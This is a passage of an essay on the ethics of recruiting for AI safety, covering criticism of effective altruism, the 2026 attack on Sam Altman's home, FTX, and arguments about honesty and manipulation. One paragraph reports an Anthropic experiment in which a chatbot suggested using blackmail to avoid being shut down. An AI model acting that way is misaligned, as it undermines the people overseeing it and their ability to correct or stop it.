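Better recruiting can address complaints about methods but does little to address complaints that the cause is mistaken. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a quarrel between people who work on AI's present harms, such as bias and the mistreatment of workers, and people who worry about losing control of AI. The first camp complained that the second was better at recruiting college students and drew money and attention away from harms already happening. These critics would have more to complain about if an AI safety group recruited twice as many students, even if it was entirely honest. The paper presents both camps as stereotypes and describes the division as exaggerated.

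In *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, published by Techdirt, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and long-standing critic of AI safety, attacks the recruiting methods of effective altruism (EA). Drawing on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, she argues that EA's leaders advertised charity for the global poor to lead recruits towards AI risk, their real aim from the beginning. Her best evidence is what EAs wrote on their own forums. In 2011 an influential member told a high-school student that the organisation which became 80,000 Hours was right to talk about "lives saved" in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", meaning existential risk. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported work on AI risk, wrote that people like him should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". In 2017 a former employee of an EA organisation was disturbed to have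 heard people say, with a wink, that global poverty was just their way of attracting recruits.

These quotations show that some influential people recommended concealment, but not that the founders agreed on a plan to mislead everyone. In the 2012 comments that Weiss-Blatt also quotes, William MacAskill mostly observes that people who start with poverty often come to care more about extinction. A 2019 guide to talking about EA warned that mentioning only one or two uncontroversial causes "might be misleading". Newcomers could still feel uneasy without such a plan. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was happy to find that the core members cared most about the far future, but he said, "with some exaggeration", that the communication somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church". This complaint applies less to separate AI safety groups.

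By 2026 reporters were writing about online video. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for about a dozen experienced creators, who had to devote 60% of their output to AI's impact on society. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, had funded 30 projects to make such content and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Working with creators appeals to campaigners because it can reach a much larger audience. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration received 1.6 million.

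This is recruiting only in a loose sense, since watching a video doesn't commit anyone to anything. Much of the criticism is also political. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now has his own political fundraising group, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness in AI, says the money going to both sides has polarised the field and distracted policymakers from civil rights.

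Drew Spartz, one of the creators, supplied a better example of a problem with methods. He made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail buried in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. The new title may be defensible if the paper supports it, but Spartz judged it by how many people clicked, much as a student group might judge an opening line by sign-ups.

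A paid creator may not share the sponsor's fears. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, says he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers can take a sponsor's interests into account if they know who paid.

| Source | Complaint | Mainly about | Would open, patient recruiting answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techdirt | EA used poverty to draw people towards AI risk | Methods | Mostly |
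| *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* | The field attracts students and money that present harms need | Cause | No |
| Truthdig | The community has become an apocalypse cult | Cause, and fear of speaking out | Only a little |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Funders pay creators to spread alarm | Both | Partly, if creators name their sponsors |

### A church that universities banned

Universities sometimes have to judge a group's methods separately from its beliefs. The International Churches of Christ, a Christian movement that recruited heavily among students in the 1980s and 1990s, expected members to recruit others and to accept close guidance from a more experienced member. In 2000, U.S. News & World Report wrote that at least 39 institutions, including Harvard and Georgia State, had at some point banned its student organisation for door-to-door recruiting, harassment or both. Other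 Christian groups continued to meet at the same universities.

The church's case is a warning to AI safety groups that administrators may act on complaints about pressure without caring whether the group is right. But the church asked for far more than a reading group does, and it taught that a person's salvation was at stake. It had also broken university rules, which a stall, a poster and a string of friendly messages usually don't. Students quietly avoiding a pushy AI safety group is a more likely outcome than a ban, and much harder to notice.

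### The attack in April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set an exterior gate on fire. Less than an hour later, the authorities say, he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that the suspect travelled to California to kill OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. It also alleges that he carried a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for killing AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and asked others to join him. His writings also described AI as a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction", according to court filings cited in Olga Rodriguez's Associated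 Press report, *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He faces state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson as well as federal charges.

The man accused of attacking the OpenAI CEO's home pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May (Newsday, 2026). *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel and who they thought might be a co-conspirator. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that his lawyer said at a July hearing that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The document and the lawyer's account are compatible, because someone can be seriously ill and also believe that AI will kill everyone.

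He had some contact with campaign groups. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI says he held no role, attended no events and received no support. Another group, Stop AI, says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

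Both groups condemned the attack, as did FLI's president in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). They still had to deal with the publicity. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, reporters were asking about a man she had never worked with. In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), she says that her group vets volunteers and controls its messaging to avoid association with extreme views.

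Stop AI had already faced a more awkward case in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a Stop AI co-founder had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. He had previously been involved in PauseAI, and Elmore says she removed him and his co-founder because they wanted to break the law in protests. Stop AI says it has since removed both men too. He was a committed activist, so his case is more relevant to recruiting than Moreno-Gama's, but the published accounts don't say how anyone recruited him.

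### Whether the warnings contributed

People began arguing about blame almost immediately. Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious people "even without explicit calls for violence". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said voicing such ideas publicly has consequences. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the attack the "logical outcome" of the message in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", as Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported.

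Moreno-Gama's own words give this view some support. In January he gave an interview to Longview Investigations, a journalism outlet whose reporters had noticed his question on Stop AI's forum. He said the arguments of Yudkowsky and two other prominent campaigners, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, were what "really got me into it". He had found their videos on YouTube and thought their opponents mostly had no good answers. When the interviewer asked whether people should stop extinction by any means necessary, he paused for a long time and said "no comment".

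That is fairly good evidence that public warnings shaped what he believed about AI. It is much weaker evidence that they made him violent, since huge numbers of people have heard the same arguments and attacked nobody. Yudkowsky and others condemned the attack. In *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, Robert Wright (2026) doesn't hold speakers morally responsible for violence they never meant to encourage, but he thinks it legitimate to ask whether some kinds of speech make it more likely. He also sees no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight than the perception that rich people are blocking regulation. Wright offers no evidence that this perception motivated Moreno-Gama either.

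Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* compares AI warnings with climate activism, which has warned of existential stakes for decades without producing the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. This is evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a very small one. If a message pushed one viewer in ten million towards violence, a video as popular as Spartz's would produce one attacker on average, and no survey could detect the effect in advance.

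PauseAI argues that without organised, peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks that ignoring people's concerns can breed resentment, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. Stop AI's answer to Moreno-Gama kept talk of violence off the forum, but it may also have ended his contact with people who could have argued with him, so it's hard to tell whether it helped.

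None of these accounts mentions a recruiter. Moreno-Gama found the arguments online and, according to PauseAI, never took part in a campaign. At most, the attack counts against the way some people in the field talk about extinction in public, and even that link is uncertain. It is not evidence that repeated meetings or tight deadlines at a student group lead to violence.

Some rhetoric is easier to judge, because a campaigner can warn that AI may kill everyone without talking about burning down labs. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he described burning down AI labs as the "proper reaction" to the AI race. He later said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

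The attack's effect on the field's reputation is also uncertain. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist of social movements, told Duffy for *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that radical outbursts have sometimes made a movement's moderates more credible. Some people outside the field cheered the attack, so campaigners may even have lost a little support by condemning it. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, expected harm, because violence could give an overwhelmingly peaceful movement a bad name.

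### What surveys can say

Americans can dislike AI without trusting the people who warn about it. In a recent NBC News poll cited by Transformer, voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. But a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who now work on AI safety, found that every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damaged relationships. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded the Frame Fellowship, says the usual response to the field outside Silicon Valley and Washington is "Who are you guys?"

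There is less evidence about what the people recruiters most want think of the field. In the 2023 survey behind the 5% median, AI researchers estimated how dangerous AI is, and a researcher could answer 5% while thinking that AI safety groups are full of fanatics. The criticisms in a survey from about 2024 came from insiders, 17 prominent AI safety experts, who mainly complained that their community was insular and its arguments too theoretical. One of them, Richard Ngo, thought the community had neglected its public image in favour of fundraising and back-room deals. He said outsiders find it hard to trust people's stated motives when those motives tend to produce "the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking".

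Applications haven't collapsed, and those to SPAR more than doubled in six months. However, the field is short of experienced managers and government officials, who may stay away even if thousands of beginners apply. A former Biden administration official told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil", and officials who have heard this may ignore recruiters.

Researchers could run a cheap, useful survey asking final-year computer science students and working engineers whether and where they had heard of AI safety groups, and whether they would consider joining one. If people who had met a recruiter were more hostile than those who had only read about AI safety, organisers would have some reason to blame their recruiting methods. They would still need to rule out that people dislike the ideas more once they understand them.

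### When caution about image misleads

Worrying about reputation can also make recruiters less honest. Some people wanted to keep quiet about AI risk in EA's public material because they expected talk of extinction to sound weird and hurt the movement's image. They avoided some ridicule at the time, but years later their advice became Weiss-Blatt's best evidence when she accused the movement of a bait-and-switch.

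Silence has other drawbacks if the danger is real. Transformer argues that AI safety advocates spent years talking mainly to researchers, executives and policymakers, partly because they feared that public attention would start a race to build superintelligence. This left room for industry lobbyists and angry populists to shape the public debate. The silence also hurt researchers. One person quoted in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* described a taboo under which anyone who raised the danger would "be mocked and treated like a crazy person", and might find it harder to get a job.

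Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a badly run popular movement could ruin two of the field's main assets, its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. He also worries that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints about AI will drop existential risk. These concerns are reasonable, but they apply more to mass campaigns than to a conversation with one student. Hearing a milder version of what the recruiter believes doesn't help that student.

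Frankness about extinction risk may not put people off. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI research non-profit Palisade Research, used to struggle to explain the risk to people outside the field. He began telling strangers in bars and airports, within the first minute of conversation, "I think we might all die", and says they usually want to hear more. They may only be curious, and he doesn't say how many changed their minds.

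The field's reputation is therefore a better reason for a recruiter to change her behavior than to hide her beliefs. If she would be embarrassed to see her invented deadline in the campus newspaper, she should stop inventing deadlines. If she is worried about how her estimate of a 20% chance of extinction would look there, she can explain how she reached it and add that many researchers put it lower. A student who thinks 20% is absurd may leave, but he'll have no grounds to tell his friends that she tricked him.

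## Consequentialist reasons to keep to honesty

A recruiter who is sure that nobody will find out may think she can invent a deadline without harming anyone's reputation. Many people would say she still shouldn't, because lying to a student wrongs him whatever the consequences. That won't persuade a consequentialist, who thinks an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. If one more researcher makes it slightly less likely that everyone dies, and the student never learns that he was tricked, a consequentialist recruiter may see no harm to weigh against that benefit.

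Other consequentialists would probably call this naive. Naive consequentialism usually means acting on the direct, visible effects of an act and ignoring its effects on trust, habits and other people's responses. In the formula S(g − d) − h, the recruiter has counted g and left out most of d. But counting more carefully doesn't settle what she should do if she still expects a lie to help. Several writers who take outcomes very seriously have argued that she should refuse to lie even then.

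### Choosing as if everyone will know

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tries to choose whichever option has the consequences he likes best. To act with integrity, he chooses as if his choice caused everyone to know, even in the past, that he is the kind of person who would make it. When deciding whether to pass on a friend's secret, for example, he considers the consequences of the friend having known that he would, in which case the friend would probably never have told him.

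Suppose an organiser invites 60 students a year to one-to-one meetings, and 12 of them join her group. (The numbers are invented.) She is thinking of keeping private notes on what makes each student lonely or insecure, so that she can time her invitations better. She expects the notes to bring in 14 students instead of 12, and thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will find them. If that happened, half the students would refuse to meet her and only 7 would join. On an ordinary calculation, she expects about 13.7 recruits with the notes and 12 without, so she keeps them. Under Christiano's rule, she has to decide as if all 60 students knew what kind of organiser she is. Keeping the notes would then leave her with 7 recruits instead of 12, so she doesn't keep them.

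The rule allows some kinds of notes. If she wrote down only what each student was studying and had already read, perhaps five of the 60 would mind enough to stay away. If these notes helped her just as much, she would still get about 13 recruits from the other 55. She could keep the notes, and she might as well tell the students about them.

Christiano defends basing a decision on a false assumption about what others know or expect. He argues that people's expectations of him come from his past behaviour, his reputation, their experience of similar people and what they can read in his manner, and that all of these give him reasons to act with integrity. He also doubts that secrecy protects people as much as they think. Suppose students have a 50% chance of catching an organiser doing something that would make them think somewhat less of her. If they had only a 5% chance, catching her might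 lower their opinion ten times as much, because they so rarely see what she does when she feels safe. The expected damage to her reputation would then be the same.

Christiano doesn't rule out lying altogether. He says he would probably lie to protect a secret if refusing to answer would give it away. A recruiter who adopts Christiano's rule therefore can't promise students that everything she tells them is true.

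Hoffman, in *Taking integrity literally* (2017), endorses something similar but thinks the rule is too vulnerable to peer pressure, because it turns other people's opinion of you into a reason for acting. If someone hid Anne Frank's family from the Nazis, the neighbours would be very disappointed if they knew, but Hoffman thinks their disappointment should have almost no moral weight. Christiano had replied that the neighbours need only imagine him behaving subversively if he disagreed with them drastically enough. Hoffman answers that letting them believe this is already dangerous, because conformist groups punish people for having their own principles, even people who mostly agree with the group.

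This is a difficulty for recruiters. Suppose the organiser's colleagues admire people who will do anything to bring in a promising student. If she imagines them all knowing that she is the kind of person who lets him go home and think, their contempt counts against being honest. She could decide that only the student's reaction matters. That seems right, but that principle isn't part of Christiano's rule.

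Hoffman's argument relies more on a habit of mind. He used to underestimate how late he would be, until he stopped trying to be on time while making the estimate and just asked himself when he would arrive. Now he often arrives earlier than he said he would. A recruiter could copy him by writing down a student's chances of getting a fellowship before she thinks about whether she wants him to apply. Hoffman also believes that someone who is used to informing people will think of honest plans more readily than manipulative ones. If he had the opposite habit, he says, he would be better at manipulating people but worse at evaluating arguments. His evidence is suggestive at best, because he is describing his own mind, but it fits Salamon's account of what happened at CFAR.

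### Distrusting a convenient conclusion

The organiser had to guess how many students would object to her notes, and she hopes the answer is very few. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) gives her a reason to distrust that guess. He thinks people evolved to believe sincerely that they are acting for the good of the group when they are benefiting themselves. His example is the revolutionary who overthrows a corrupt ruler for everyone's benefit and then becomes corrupt himself. The revolutionary may have been sincere, but he was running on what Yudkowsky calls "corrupted hardware", so his belief that seizing power was altruistic was poor evidence that it would help anyone.

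Yudkowsky concludes that people should not cheat their way to power, even when cheating seems to be good for the group. He regards this as consequentialist reasoning by people who know their judgement is unreliable. He wouldn't recommend the rule to a society of AIs that made well-calibrated estimates, and he thinks it could be right for such an AI to sacrifice one innocent person to save five.

Some invented numbers show how much the bias could matter. Suppose a recruiter is tempted to deceive a student 100 times over her career, and deception would do more good than harm on five of those occasions. She approves 90% of the good deceptions and 40% of the bad ones. On average, she will approve 4.5 good deceptions and 38 bad ones, so when she decides that a deception is justified, she is right only about one time in nine. If she approved just 2% of the bad ones, she would be right about 70%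 of the time.

The argument therefore depends on how biased she is and in which direction, as Yudkowsky accepts. He imagines creatures who overestimate the harm they do to others whenever they benefit themselves. They would need a rule to go ahead anyway, because otherwise they would refuse to breathe for fear of using somebody else's oxygen.

### People who are proud of their honesty

One of Yudkowsky's critics thinks that many people who accept this argument are biased in the other direction, and that "naive consequentialism" has become a phrase people use to end discussion. The critic imagines someone who fears extinction from AI. The public ignores his articles and appeals, and a friend convinces him that he would do more to slow AI down by writing about its water use, carbon emissions and mining. He doesn't find these environmental arguments convincing, and he prides himself on caring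 about the truth above everything else.

He would gain almost nothing personally by writing the articles. He would lose his picture of himself, and others generally judge people who break rules more harshly than people who keep them. If he refuses because the plan is "naive", he may be choosing what is comfortable. The critic agrees that anyone who plans to assassinate a president and take over, supposedly to reduce AI risk, should doubt his own motives. But in less extreme cases, the critic wants people to ask which way they are biased and how much harm a mistake in either direction would do.

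This is a good objection. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't prove that dishonesty never helps, and if the man is right about the danger, protecting his self-image matters little by comparison. The objection is also a fair criticism of people who lazily call a proposal naive without naming a consequence its author has overlooked. One such consequence here is that readers who believed the articles might be satisfied if an AI company used less water, even if its AI was just as likely to kill them.

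Unlike the man with the articles, a recruiter gains quite a lot when a student says yes. Her funder may count him as a success, her friends will probably congratulate her, and she feels more confident that her arguments are right. If she is also proud of her honesty, that biases her in the other direction, but the two biases probably don't cancel out, because they affect different acts. Pride makes it hard for her to tell a student something she knows is false. It does much less to stop her from inviting him to dinner in the week when he is loneliest, or from leaving out the experts who disagree with her, since she can do both and still think of herself as honest. Recruiters may therefore be most biased in favour of manipulation that doesn't require a lie.

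The critic's point does apply to recruiters who are too timid. Someone who hates the thought of being pushy may never send a second message, or may hide how worried she is. She should probably be bolder, but she can follow up and say how worried she is without deceiving anyone.

Another reason for honesty is that mistakenly choosing it does less harm than mistakenly choosing deception. If she wrongly decides against deceiving a student, she can still ask him openly, and he may well say yes. If she wrongly decides to deceive him, she may lose him and several of his friends. Suppose the second mistake is three times as bad as the first. She should then deceive him only if she is at least 75% sure that it will do more good than harm, and a recruiter who is right one time in nine has no good reason to be that sure. She could get a better estimate by describing the plan to someone who gains nothing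 if the student joins, such as a friend who works in another field.

### Becoming someone who won't lie

A recruiter who is honest only because it pays also runs the risk that students may realise it. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* illustrates this with two surgeons in a city that is short of organs for transplant. Neither would murder a patient for his organs, Andrew because he finds murder abhorrent and almost unthinkable, and Bob because he thinks the risk of discovery is too great. Most people would rather have Andrew operate on them, because Bob might conclude, wrongly or, worse, correctly, that nobody would find out.

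If Bob wants more patients, even for purely altruistic reasons, he should try to become more like Andrew. The same goes for lying. People trust someone who abhors lying more than someone who worries about getting a reputation as a liar. Suppose a student asks a recruiter whether she would tell him if she thought he was unsuited to the work. He will be more reassured by "Of course" than by an explanation of how deception harms the field in the long run.

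This matters more in AI safety than in most fields. Students can't easily check what a recruiter thinks about timelines or the students' chances of success. They may also know that she believes the survival of humanity is at stake. If they think she decides what to say by weighing consequences, they have to wonder whether she has put that stake ahead of their interests.

A consequentialist who sees good reasons to find lying abhorrent can't just decide to do so, much as Pascal's wager can show someone that believing in God would be useful without making him believe. The change also has to be more or less permanent, because people won't be reassured by a constraint if they think she might find a good enough reason to drop it. She also has to show them that the change is real. One commenter asked why a consequentialist shouldn't just pretend, and another answered that people are fairly good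 at reading each other's motives. A third thought that getting angry when someone lies to you might be weak evidence that you really hate lying. But a consequentialist can also be sincerely angry about lies because of the damage they do.

The post's best answer to the first difficulty is that most consequentialists already have some of these constraints. A recruiter who feels uneasy as she types a false deadline has an aversion to lying and only needs to stop arguing herself out of it.

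A group may find it easier than one person to prove its honesty. A student group can publish its rules on notes and deadlines, let students read what organisers have written about them, and ask an outsider to handle complaints. Groups may also have more reason than individuals to give up calculating consequences. The philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Railton suggested an argument that consequentialism tells people not to accept it. *Is act-consequentialism self-effacing?* argues that their reasoning fails for individuals, but that a slightly different argument may succeed for groups.

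People who want constraints still have to decide which ones to adopt. In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander asks whether he could exaggerate the benefits of a very effective charity on his blog to get readers to donate. A recruiter who exaggerates a student's prospects does something similar. Alexander starts with a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works, but this doesn't forbid the exaggeration, because mild misinformation is already everywhere online. The best rule he can come up with forbids doing what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so badly that keeping to it means losing to opponents who don't. This rule allows Ukraine to keep its army, even though it would be better if no country had one, but forbids Alexander from misleading his readers.

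The exception probably doesn't cover recruiters, even if AI companies flatter the same students, because programmes such as MATS already get far more applicants than they can accept. But Alexander can't say how large a disadvantage would be enough for the exception to apply. He thinks he would still have to follow the rule if he lost 10% of his subscriptions to misleading bloggers, and he isn't sure that losing any larger share would justify breaking it.

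*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that whether someone has broken a deontological rule depends on what he believed. A volunteer who reads out a false statistic from a script he trusts hasn't lied, though the organiser who made it up has. This is fair to the volunteer, but it leaves room for self-deception. A recruiter who gradually comes to believe whichever AI timelines get the most sign-ups can obey a rule against lying and still mislead the students she meets.

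### Rules that make plans predictable

In *Ethical Design Patterns* (September 2025), Anna Salamon compares ethics with writing software. Programmers can't manage a large program if changing any part of it might break all the others, so they use "design patterns", tested ways of organising code that keep it simple enough to understand. Salamon thinks direct calculation about large human affairs is just as unmanageable, because people respond to each other in so many ways that it is often hard to tell whether an act will help or hurt. Her examples of things that backfire include price controls, pressure on family members and well-funded campaigns to manipulate the public. She thinks efforts to reduce AI risk have backfired fairly often too, though she doesn't try to count the cases.

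Many ordinary plans do work, however. When Salamon wants tea, she can get it by buying some. She thinks people can usually predict what will happen when they use their own property, make friends or share facts, because they can do these things without getting in the way of what anyone else wants. Rules such as "don't steal" helped make this possible.

If she is right, an honest recruiter has a much easier job. She tells the student what she knows and he wants to know, and neither has to outwit the other. A manipulative recruiter has to guess what he suspects, what his friends will tell him and which of her colleagues might expose her. She may still succeed, but she has much less reason to be confident that g is larger than d.

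People can also invent new rules of this kind. Salamon credits Mothers Against Drunk Driving, an American campaign group, with making it obvious that people shouldn't drink and drive. The phrase "designated driver" helped by answering the objection that people had no other way to get home. Recruiters could adopt a rule that nobody makes a career decision at a retreat. An organiser could follow it even when she was tired, frightened about AI and very keen to recruit a particular student.

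Salamon considers whether "don't die" should override less important rules. She believes that if most experts think a technology has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone, we probably shouldn't let companies build it. The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, so AI may not meet her condition. Many people hesitate to support such a ban because they fear it would damage something else they value. For example, a government with the power to stop AI development might use that power to become totalitarian.

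She answers that putting survival first might sometimes be the best course, but that it has serious drawbacks. She argues, for example, that a movement that ignored the danger of totalitarianism would make it more likely than necessary. People who hate totalitarianism would start to oppose AI safety, and might confuse the public about the risks in order to win. The movement's own members would work with less energy and think less clearly, because part of them would still object. They might lose related habits, such as respecting other people's freedom when they could easily do so. And people who wanted power for its own sake could use AI safety as a cover story, while sincere advocates mistook them for allies.

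Salamon was writing about AI policy, but she thinks ignoring other important rules would have similar costs. In recruiting, students and colleagues who cared about honesty would leave or become opponents, organisers would get used to ignoring their own discomfort, and people who enjoy manipulating others would find a group that gave them an excuse.

She would rather look for "bridging" rules that let people keep both values. Jewish law, for instance, tells people to break the Sabbath if that might save a life, and this exception works even when everyone knows about it. A similar exception allowing recruiters to tell lies that might save humanity would fail if students knew about it, because they would have no reason to believe what recruiters told them.

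Some readers thought Salamon hadn't shown that ethical rules do as much as she claims. One pointed out that societies acted on cigarettes, leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals only after enormous visible damage. He or she blamed the delay on a lack of undeniable evidence and the influence of concentrated interests, but noted that campaigners got laws passed against genetically modified food without clear scientific evidence of harm. If so, questionable persuasion doesn't always backfire. Another reader complained that the post was a list of "just-so stories" for rules Salamon already liked.

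Old rules can also fail in new circumstances, as Salamon's example of Ignaz Semmelweis shows. In Vienna in the 1840s, he had strong evidence that doctors could prevent many deaths among women in childbirth by washing their hands, but the hospital fired him. Salamon suspects that people had no acceptable way to say that respected doctors were killing their patients. Someone who thinks AI is equally unprecedented might doubt that traditional rules apply to it. That doubt may be justified for rules about governing AI, but a recruiter talking to a nineteen-year-old is a familiar situation.

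### The FTX fraud

People who warn against breaking rules for the greater good often cite Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who said he planned to give away about 99% of his wealth. More than a million people lost money through the fraud. He is serving a 25-year sentence, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). He had claimed that he could have repaid FTX's customers in full, but Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reports that the court found this didn't matter, given the strength of the evidence against him.

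Caroline Ellison, who ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda, testified in October 2023 that he was a utilitarian, which she explained as trying to create the greatest good for the greatest number. She said he thought rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" didn't fit into that framework, and that his views slowly influenced hers (Fortune, 2023). When she started at Alameda, she wouldn't have believed that she would one day send false balance sheets to lenders. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie’*, she also said he believed that utilitarian justifications for such rules didn't work, so he had apparently considered arguments of this kind and rejected them.

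Ellison's testimony is good evidence that people can gradually reason themselves out of ordinary honesty and then do enormous harm, including to the causes they meant to help. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning caused the fraud. Ellison had been convicted too, so she had a motive to blame Bankman-Fried's influence. Futurism noted that he had admitted, nearly a year before she testified, that the "ethics stuff" was "mostly a front". If that was true, he wasn't a sincere consequentialist who miscalculated. People with no interest in utilitarianism also commit fraud. And nobody can cite a fraud that funded good works and was never discovered, so the known cases will make such schemes look worse than they are.

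In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), William MacAskill writes that even a pure utilitarian has very strong reasons to act with integrity, and should be extremely sceptical of any reasoning that departs wildly from common-sense morality. But his advice on preventing another fraud like the one at FTX is mostly about supervision. Three people besides Sam Bankman-Fried took part, and MacAskill had heard no misgivings about any of them. People who described one of the three to him all said the man seemed kind, thoughtful and honest. FTX had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer. One commenter argued that the kind of consequentialist reasoning common in EA partly motivated the fraud, and disagreed with those who saw EA only as a victim.

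MacAskill also compares EAs with motorists in a 30 mph zone where nearly everyone drives at 35. He thinks EAs should drive at 30 because outsiders now trust them less. Another commenter replied that Bankman-Fried had been doing 60, and that the EAs who noticed hadn't stopped him. Recruiters can probably learn more from that reply. An organiser who has talked herself into inventing a deadline may not see what is wrong with her reasoning, but her co-organiser can read the message and tell her not to send it.

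## Duties to the recruit, and whether an emergency suspends them

Suppose a recruiter tells a student that he has to accept a place by Friday, a deadline she has made up. He cancels a weekend at home, says yes, and turns out to be very good at the work. Five years later he is glad he joined, and he never learns that she lied. Judged by its consequences, the lie gives her little to regret except the risk she took that it would go badly. Many people would still say that she wronged him. If they are right, she also needs to know whether the danger from AI could make that permissible.

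### How a trick can wrong someone it helps

Few philosophers, if any, defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when it hurts people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation. That view would imply that manipulating someone into a better life needs no excuse. Showing that nudges benefit people, for example, doesn't settle the debate about them.

Immanuel Kant's explanation is that we must never treat a person merely as a means. "Merely" matters because people often use each other without doing anything wrong. Waiters use diners to get tips, and a recruiter uses a student's talent for maths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, much of the debate about the word comes from a short passage about a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. Kant wrote that the lender "cannot possibly agree"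 to this. Onora O'Neill takes him to mean that you can consent to something only if you could stop it by refusing. The lender can refuse the loan, but he can't refuse to take part in a fraud he doesn't know about. Similarly, the student can turn down the place, but because he thinks the invented deadline is real, he can't object to the deception.

The recruiter might answer that she and the student want the same thing, since both hope to prevent a catastrophe. One Kantian account looks instead at her proximate end, meaning the direct result she wants from the trick. Someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay it may want it for cancer research, which the lender would applaud, but the lender still doesn't share the borrower's aim of not repaying him. Similarly, although the student shares the recruiter's hope of preventing a catastrophe, he probably doesn't share her aim of making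 him decide before he has had time to think, because it conflicts with his own aim of choosing carefully.

This account does allow some deception. In an example of Derek Parfit's, you can save a witness from a killer called Brown only by telling her a lie that she will repeat to him, and she would tell it badly if she knew it was a lie. She surely wants Brown to be fooled, so it seems wrong to say that you are merely using her. A recruiter has less reason to assume that her student would thank her if he understood the stakes. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, but she has known him for a month and is guessing what he wants to do with his life. She could ask him instead. If he likes a friend to hold him to deadlines, she can do that without tricking him.

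Massimo Renzo explains the wrong slightly differently. He thinks a manipulator leaves her target's judgement working but makes it serve her own ends. When the student hears about Friday, he reasons sensibly. He checks his savings, rings his parents and decides he can't risk losing the place. But the recruiter has arranged things so that his sensible reasoning leads to the answer she wanted. Renzo thinks this is wrong even if she does it for the student's happiness, because she still imposes her aim on him when he should be free to choose.

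A consequentialist can agree that the student lost something on Friday even if he never finds out. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, argues that the consequences of an act include those that depend on the attitude behind it, such as the respect I give you when I act out of respect. But a consequentialist will weigh the student's loss against everything else. In the formula S(g − d) − h, the loss belongs in h, which hardly matters when S is 10¹⁶ lives, whereas Kant's principle isn't supposed to weaken as the stakes rise.

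### Whether autonomy is the problem

Many people would say the recruiter violated the student's autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own, not the product of manipulative or distorting forces. By that definition, manipulation almost automatically conflicts with autonomy.

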